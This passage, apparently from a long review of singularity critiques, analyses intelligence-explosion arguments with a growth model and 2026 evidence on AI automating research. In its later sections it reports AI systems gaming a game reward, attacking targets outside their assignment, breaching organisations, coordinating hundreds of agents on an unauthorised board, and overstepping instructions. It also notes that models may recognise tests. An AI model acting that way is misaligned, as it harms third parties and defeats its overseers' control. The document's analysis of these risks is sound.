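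(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule estimates a coin's chance of landing heads from its past tosses, giving about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. With a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time, it does nearly as well after a couple of hundred tosses as a rule built for that coin, and it also adapts to every other biased coin. Neither rule beats guessing if all sequences of tosses are equally likely, as the no-free-lunch theorem assumes when it averages over cases. But the real world has patterns, and some methods can learn many more of them than others, which is all the generality an intelligence explosion requires.

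Chollet also notes that children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities, and that people with extremely high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky answers the second point by arguing that all human brains have nearly the same design, so we can learn little from the differences between them about what a very different mind could do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, he points out, but it would have been a mistake to infer from this that humans couldn't.

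Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game, to show that a machine need not inherit a culture. This is a good counterexample to the claim that skill always needs a long upbringing. But Go has exact rules, and a program that plays itself gets the result of each game almost immediately. A researcher has to test a new idea for training AI on real computers, perhaps for weeks, so Chollet may still be right about AI research.

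He also argues that no single person could design a human-level AI, because that takes a whole civilisation, and that no single AI will be able to design its successor. Ted Chiang took a similar position in a *New Yorker* essay in March 2021. According to *Until Its Time Comes*, a response that agrees with most of his arguments, Chiang held that recursive self-improvement happens to human civilisation as a whole and not to individuals. The University of Notre Dame quotes him as saying that an intelligence explosion looks "less plausible" on closer scrutiny.

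Chiang's best example is a compiler, a program that translates the code programmers write into code a machine can run. Suppose a programmer designs a better compiler and has her old one translate it. The new compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old one translated it. So she has the new compiler translate its own code, and now it is fast as well. The program has improved itself, but if she repeats the step she will only get another copy. Any further improvement requires a better design, which the compiler cannot supply.

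The example shows that a program can improve itself once and then stop, but it doesn't show that every program must stop. A compiler only translates code, whereas AI systems now write and revise code, including code for training other AI systems.

The point about civilisation is also weaker than it first appears. Yudkowsky mentions a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online, which suggests that human brains combine inefficiently. But Kasparov had learned from centuries of other people's chess, so Chollet could cite the same game in his favour. A better reply is that a company could run thousands of copies of an AI that does research and divide the work among them. This group would resemble a research community more than an individual, so Chollet and Chiang would have to explain why only a human community can improve itself.

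Chollet's strongest argument is that when people improve one part of a system, another part becomes a bottleneck, so self-improvement rarely becomes explosive. He believes this is why science has progressed at a roughly steady pace. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, though he blames bureaucracy, and answers that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. He also guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but still had to wait for computers to run their experiments, progress might become only fifty times faster. He offers this as a reason to expect rapid change, but by his own estimate a bottleneck could absorb most of the gain.

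### Thorstad on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) concedes more than the other critics by accepting, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He then gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate.

- Long periods of accelerating growth are rare, so anyone who predicts one needs unusually good evidence. A famous model published in 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion.
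- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. In the 2000s they approved fewer than one.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast.
- Physical limits intervene. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.
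- Large increases in computing power have brought modest gains in performance. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvement.

The fifth reason depends on the choice of units. In chess ratings, a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a program that gains points steadily improves its odds exponentially. Chalmers, on the other side of the debate, wrote that his own argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it. The best unit for this dispute is how fast a system does AI research, since that determines whether the loop speeds up.

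Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example is more damaging. The example is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is not evidence about the fiftieth generation of machines. It also depends on equating intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed a computer.

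Thorstad is equally effective against Bostrom, who calculates how fast a system's intelligence grows by dividing the design effort applied to it by its "recalcitrance", or how much effort each gain requires. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and in his model intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. He supports the assumption with Moore's Law, supposing that capacity doubled every 18 months or so while effort stayed roughly constant. But Thorstad cites economists who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so companies had to do about eighteen times as much research to keep up the same pace.

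### A model of the loop

A small growth model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let C be the total research effort that has gone into AI so far, and let S be the level of AI software. Assume that machines do all the research, and that better software does it proportionately faster:

S = C^r, and C grows at rate S.

The number r is how many times S doubles when C doubles once. The table starts from C = 1 and shows how long each doubling of S takes, in arbitrary units.

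| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 | Explosion |

When r is 0.5, doubling S requires four times as much total effort. After each doubling, the software works twice as fast but has four times as much work to do before the next one, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. When r is 2, total effort has to rise by only about 41 percent for each doubling. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, and S would become infinite at time 1 if there were no physical limit.

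Machines do all the research in every row of the table, so complete automation doesn't guarantee an explosion. Ideas also get harder to find in every row. Even when r is 2, the second unit of effort quadruples S, while the third multiplies it by only 2.25. Thorstad is therefore right that discoveries become harder, but he also has to show that the difficulty grows faster than the machines' ability to make them.

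His evidence about computer chips points the other way. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteenfold. Assuming that total effort grew about as much as yearly effort, r for chips was roughly 5. We can't infer r for AI software from this, because chips and programs improve in different ways, and a chip with more transistors does not design its successor. But it shows that research productivity can fall a long way while r stays far above 1.

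The model's other assumption, that software twice as good does research twice as fast, is probably too generous. AI researchers need computing power for their experiments, and a cleverer researcher still has to wait for the results. Yudkowsky's guess, for example, is that a thousandfold increase in the speed of thought makes research fifty times faster. If the same relation holds throughout, C grows at about S^0.57 instead of S, and an explosion requires r to be greater than about 1.8 instead of 1.

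Thorstad's nine-tenths example sets a stricter limit. If a tenth of the work can never go faster, research can never go more than ten times as fast, so the doublings cannot keep getting shorter, whatever the value of r. But a bottleneck can shrink, because researchers who cannot get more computers can run smaller experiments or get better at predicting which ones are worth running. The technical dispute is therefore about the value of r and how much limited computing power and the need for experiments slow research.

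### What the evidence of 2026 measures

The economist Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors examine several models of this kind in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They distinguish a feedback loop from a self-sustaining acceleration, which people often confuse. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, which has long been true of AI and arguably of most technologies. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI systems speed up progress in AI even if human labour, computing power for training and other outside inputs don't grow. They derive the condition for this acceleration from elasticities, such as the r in the model above. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent.

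METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wants to know whether to expect capabilities to accelerate (METR, 2026). The term "recursive self-improvement" does not answer this by itself. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, for instance, uses it even for cases where humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon stop.

AI companies' figures mostly show that a feedback loop exists. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and later had agents write and edit whole files. Anthropic said that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from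 less than 1 percent in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind that figure.

Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained twofold speed-up. The two results are compatible. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a 100-day project would take 74 days, about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. In practice, Claude takes some time and people have to check its results, though it may also help with the work that humans lead.

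OpenAI's spending on agents has risen even more steeply. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from a company report showing that the median researcher's use of coding agents cost almost nothing in February, about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day by late August. He guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart does not measure research output. In the same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", but according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), humans had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

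Tests of AI models as researchers have provided less support for the idea of an intelligence explosion. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, contestants made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, an average of about 4 percent per step. METR estimated, very uncertainly, that each 1 percent gain in speed took humans about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, and that most of that time went into ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 and the March 2026 version of the program, which contestants had already improved many times. AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

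This test is relevant because faster training is one way for AI to improve AI. But the models started after the easy improvements had been made, and a small contest may not represent work at a large company.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) set a less well-defined task, giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did similarly on one of the papers. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be overly critical of other people's answers to their own questions. Still, the failures suggest that research judgement is a bottleneck that coding skill does not remove.

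Some prominent researchers expect this bottleneck to weaken soon. In September, more than twenty of them, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a paper whose tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, as Exame reported in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026). If they are right, machines could soon do most of the research, as the growth model assumes. But the extrapolations cover how long a project AI can complete, not how much each completed project would speed up the next. Two companies could therefore both automate all their research and still fall in different rows of the table.

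### What would prove the critics wrong

Researchers could roughly test for an intelligence explosion by measuring how long each doubling of software performance takes as AI takes over the research. If each doubling took less time than the last while a company's staff and computing power stayed fixed, Thorstad would be wrong about that period of growth. If the doublings took longer and longer even with AI doing all the research, Good's explosion would have failed to start, however impressive the machines were. Neither result would show what would happen next, because r can change. Thorstad objects that Chalmers inferred too much from one moment in history, and the same objection would apply to critics who did so.

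Claims about r, or about how long experiments delay research, concern quantities that both sides could agree to estimate. No such estimate could refute Sandel's claim that parents should accept children they did not design, or Proudfoot's that a copy of a person is somebody else. Some technical critics also make claims that are hard to measure. Chollet's denial that general intelligence exists is closer to a framing objection, and Thorstad doesn't specify how much evidence would be extraordinary enough.

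The value of r doesn't depend on whether an explosion would be good, so someone who longs for superintelligence and someone who dreads it can agree that r is 2, or that it is 0.5. Thorstad points out that doubts about the explosion should affect both. The optimist has less reason to pay a company to preserve her brain now, since the company may go out of business before anyone can revive her. The pessimist should think it less likely that one machine will gain power over everyone before people can respond, though he may still fear what slower machines could do.

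## How the objections have fared as AI advanced

Critics who reject the singularity narrative on moral, religious or political grounds have often also made claims about what software can or cannot do. These claims can be false even if the objections are sound. Several of the claims are now old enough to check, as are some of the dates that believers gave.

### Lanier's claims about software

In 2000 Lanier wrote that before computers could design their own successors, someone would have to write the software to start the process. He said people had given "absolutely no evidence" that they could write it, which was true at the time. The only alternative he considered was that computers would somehow become clever on their own, which he thought was a fantasy.

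Developers found a way he had not considered. They wrote programs that train a network on enormous amounts of text, and the trained networks could write software. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and estimates how long a task can be before a model working alone fails half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that length was three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

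A model that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work, and METR's tasks have clearer goals than most jobs. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent time-horizon estimates by up to a fifth. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

By Anthropic's own measurement, the share of its code written by AI rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80 percent by May 2026. The figure measures how much AI-written code staff accept, not how good it is. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. The study gives some support to Lanier's complaint that software does not improve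 as fast as the machines it runs on.

However, his remark about the missing evidence is out of date. People have now written software that does part of the work of designing its successor, though nobody has shown that it could continue that work without people.

In the same essay, Lanier also said a program would certainly win the cash prize in the annual Turing test. That contest, the Loebner Prize, lapsed after 2019 with its largest prizes unclaimed. But in 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a character, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. This result counts in Lanier's favour, since he expected a machine to pass and said it would prove little. He also predicted, half in jest, that if chips kept improving for twenty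 or thirty years, looking after computers would occupy almost everyone on a "planet of helpdesks", but nothing like that has happened.

His worst guess about safety was that the maddening faults of computers are the best insurance humanity has. He joked that a Windows crash would save people from superintelligent robots. But faults can also let intruders in. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious package from one of them ran on 15 systems.

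### Cegłowski's claims about experiments and tinkering

In his 2016 talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Less than two months later, OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle a lagoon where targets kept reappearing, while its boat caught fire and hit other boats. It didn't finish the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players. This was a small, harmless experiment on one of the dangers he was discussing, that a machine will pursue the goal it was given instead of the one its makers meant.

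The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

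Cegłowski's claim still holds for the superintelligent machines Bostrom wrote about, because nobody can experiment on them before they exist. Good behaviour in today's tests may not carry over to a system clever enough to recognise when it is being tested.

He also said that working AI came from training fairly simple networks on large amounts of data, which left "no place to recursively tweak" them except by retraining on even more data. He was right that data mattered a great deal and that trained networks are hard to understand, but developers have found plenty to adjust. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the best, had sped up part of the code used to train its Gemini models, cutting training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini, so this was a very small case of AI improving the process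 that produces it. It also worked by a kind of evolution, a method Lanier had written that he would not count on to write code.

Developers can also improve the program around a model without retraining the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports the model's scores on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard surrounding program and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's methods for managing what stays in the model's context. Humans designed those methods, so the gap shows only that the surrounding program can be improved. Whether AI can keep finding such improvements is the same question that the objection about diminishing returns raises.

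Two of Cegłowski's jokes also contain factual claims. He said that a machine on a server would have to talk people into things, and that Stephen Hawking could not talk his cat into a carrier. AI has since become persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. AI also doesn't always need people's help. METR reported in August 2026 that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack.

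His other joke was about a brilliant roommate who did nothing but smoke and play *World of Warcraft*. He argued that an AI might be equally idle, so nobody should assume that it will want to improve itself. That is a fair reply to anyone who argues that an AI will improve itself because it wants to. It matters less now because companies assign AI research to their models regardless of whether the models have such a motive.

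### The believers' dates

Lanier wrote that his opponents expected a "criticality" around 2020, after which being human would be impossible or very different. The year passed without one. This counts against anyone who held that view, but not against Kurzweil, who had given later dates.

In 1993, Vinge forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Nobody had created it by 2023, but the first forecast was only about the means. That forecast was right if methods known in 2023 eventually prove sufficient, and nobody can tell yet whether they will. The second forecast's range ends in about four years.

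He also expected the automation of increasingly high-level jobs as a symptom along the way. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement", so the symptom is at most mild.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 is harder to judge because he has described the event in different ways. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do". Taken literally, this includes physical work such as mending a boiler, so an excellent chatbot would not be enough. He also has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029. Their rules require each judge to interview each candidate for two hours, so a five-minute chat does not settle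 the bet.

Other forecasters now disagree with Kurzweil's date by a few years to two decades, though Bill Gates once said that nobody was better at predicting the future of AI. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was October 2032 for the first general AI system, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) chose 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Under that survey's demanding standard, AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

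### Horgan stops smirking

The science journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he was the token sceptic. He told the audience that he had not enjoyed becoming a godlike cosmic computer during a drug trip. In *IEEE Spectrum* the same year, he called the singularity an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy and told engineers to work on real problems.

In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) writes that it is "no longer enough to smirk" because of ChatGPT and Donald Trump. ChatGPT surprised him, and he thinks such systems will last even if the investment bubble bursts. Some of the richest believers in the singularity have grown close to Trump, who has boosted investment in AI and cut its regulation. Horgan now wants people to scrutinise and expose those believers, and he praises Becker's book for doing so.

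He has therefore changed his mind more about the believers' importance than about their forecast. He stands by the charge of pseudoscience, arguing that there have been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since 2008. That is too strong, since drugs that release the immune system against tumours have transformed the treatment of advanced melanoma since 2011, and in 2024 American regulators approved the first schizophrenia drug in decades to work in a new way. But progress has been steady and far slower than Kurzweil's curves suggest. The American cancer death rate has fallen by only about a third since 1991, partly because people smoke less.

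### Hofstadter's fear

Hofstadter feared AI before 2023, the year people often say his fear began. In an interview quoted in Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI*, he said he would have been "extremely upset" if researchers had come close to human intelligence, because it would have made him fear that human minds were not deep. He considered Kurzweil's optimism a deeply pessimistic view of the mind. His former student Melanie Mitchell says he told a room of Google engineers in 2014 that he was terrified.

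Hofstadter later changed his estimate of how soon machines would approach the human mind. He had assumed it would take hundreds of years. By June 2023, in the interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, part of him expected them to eclipse humanity in five years and part of him expected it in twenty. He described his core beliefs as "collapsing".

One of those beliefs was about how a mind has to work. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter argued that a self is a "strange loop", which arises when a system's representation of itself affects the system. He was astonished that language models could seem to think although signals pass through their networks in only one direction. Aaronson (2026) draws the same lesson in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, writing that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are well defined enough to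 judge, and that nobody had to build in anything about self-reference. A defender of strange loops could answer that a model reads back each word it produces before choosing the next. Aaronson dismisses this as "just dynamical feedback".

Hofstadter kept scoffing after he became afraid. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reports that in July 2023 he read an explanation of why he wrote his famous book, which GPT-4 had written as if it were him, and called it "a travesty". The full interview, in Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, helps to explain how he could hold both attitudes. He thinks symbols have meaning when they reliably track things in the world. If a chatbot's words have meaning, he reasons, then it has ideas, so it thinks and is conscious to some degree. But it can do so only slightly and still write nonsense. He mentions a chatbot that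 claimed to prove that 3*n* + 1 is odd for every whole number *n*, although it is 4 when *n* is 1.

Hofstadter was still of two minds in May 2026, when he published a paper called "Is there an 'I' in AI?" in a Royal Society journal. Norton quotes it at length in *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*, a blog essay written with AI's help. One model gave mostly sensible advice on piling up nine eggs, a laptop and some other objects, but its explanation of why a nail would not roll away made no sense. Hofstadter wrote that such blunders revive his doubt that models have concepts at all, and that this doubt is "a huge relief". Yet he suspects that a machine with a real self may exist "perhaps even by 2033".

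Mitchell collects similar blunders and is much calmer. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she explains why AI does not think or reason as humans do and how researchers could measure it better. Her approach is sounder, because nobody can determine what a model understands from a few odd answers about eggs and nails. Hofstadter's testimony still carries some weight because he hates what he came to believe, so wishful thinking cannot explain his belief as it might explain Kurzweil's forecast.

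### Where Lanier and Stross stand

In April 2026 Lanier told an audience at Brown University that AI is "a collaboration of humans" rather than a thing, according to the university's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026). He said the tool is useful and could lead to new scientific theories, provided that people credit those whose work it draws on. In 2000 he had called the whole enterprise of AI an intellectual mistake that kept producing bad software. He has since become much friendlier to the technology but still objects to how people describe it.

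Jaron Lanier still thinks that a Turing test may show people becoming more like machines, and he told The Creative Process that social media has had this effect. Landymore, in *VR Pioneer Warns That AI Could Drive Us All Insane*, reports that he finds the question of whether AI will take over the world "ridiculous" and fears mass insanity instead. Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, describes a podcast on which he compared a language model to a version of Wikipedia whose contributors are less visible and less willing. He thinks that treating models as human work would make their errors and security problems easier to solve and would help get the contributors paid.

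The case for paying the people who wrote the training data does not depend on any forecast. The claim about security does need evidence, and knowing who wrote the data would not obviously have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Describing AI as a "collaboration" also does not limit what a model can discover. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Lanier could say that the manuscripts rest on centuries of human mathematics, but every human mathematician's work also rests on earlier mathematics.

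Stross has moved towards the sociological objection. In a November 2023 talk, "We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus", he complained that technology billionaires had mistaken the science fiction they grew up with for a set of plans. His 2011 forecast that people would want AI to serve and not to command has held up well as a claim about demand. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping its instructions, which it would be unlikely to do if customers wanted machines with aims of their own. But Stross also inferred that such machines would be rare, and the Astra case suggests that builders can want an obedient machine and fail to make one.

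### What each objection depends on

In this table, the forecast is that self-improving machines will bring sudden and total change within a few decades.

| Objection | Does it assume the forecast is false? | If the forecast comes true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a secular religion | No, though the charge of blind faith assumes that the evidence is poor | Weaker as a reason for doubt; the resemblance remains | Believers lower their estimates when tests go against them |
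| It presents choices as destiny | No | Weaker if nobody could have prevented it; stronger if companies raced because they thought so | Governments enforce strict limits together, and the machines arrive on schedule anyway |
| It misdescribes intelligence | Partly, since it expects trade-offs or missing abilities | Weaker | One system surpasses specialists in many unrelated fields |
| A copy is not the person | No | Stronger, because people may be offered copying | No observation, only a better argument about identity |
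| The future is not worth wanting | No | Stronger, because people have to decide | People with much longer lives or greater powers keep the projects and attachments that critics expect them to lose |
| It is ugly or cheap | Only when critics treat bad taste as a sign of error | Weaker as a sign of error; stronger as a complaint about daily life | Tasteless forecasts prove as accurate as tasteful ones, and people thrive in the world they describe |
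| It serves those who tell it | Only when critics call the promise empty | Weaker about empty promises; stronger about power | Companies back binding limits that cost them money |
| Its believers are cult-like | No, but it treats their behaviour as evidence against the forecast | Weaker | Movements that were right looked just as odd |
| Technical critique | Yes, or it expects slower change | It fails | Software improves ever faster while staff and computing power stay fixed |

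If the forecast comes true, Horgan's charge of pseudoscience will look bad, but his objection about self-interest could look stronger, because the billionaires he worries about may own the machines.

The objection about copies is the only one in the table that no experiment could affect. If a clinic uploaded Anna, the program might thank the staff for saving her life, but Proudfoot would expect it to say the same thing even if Anna were dead.
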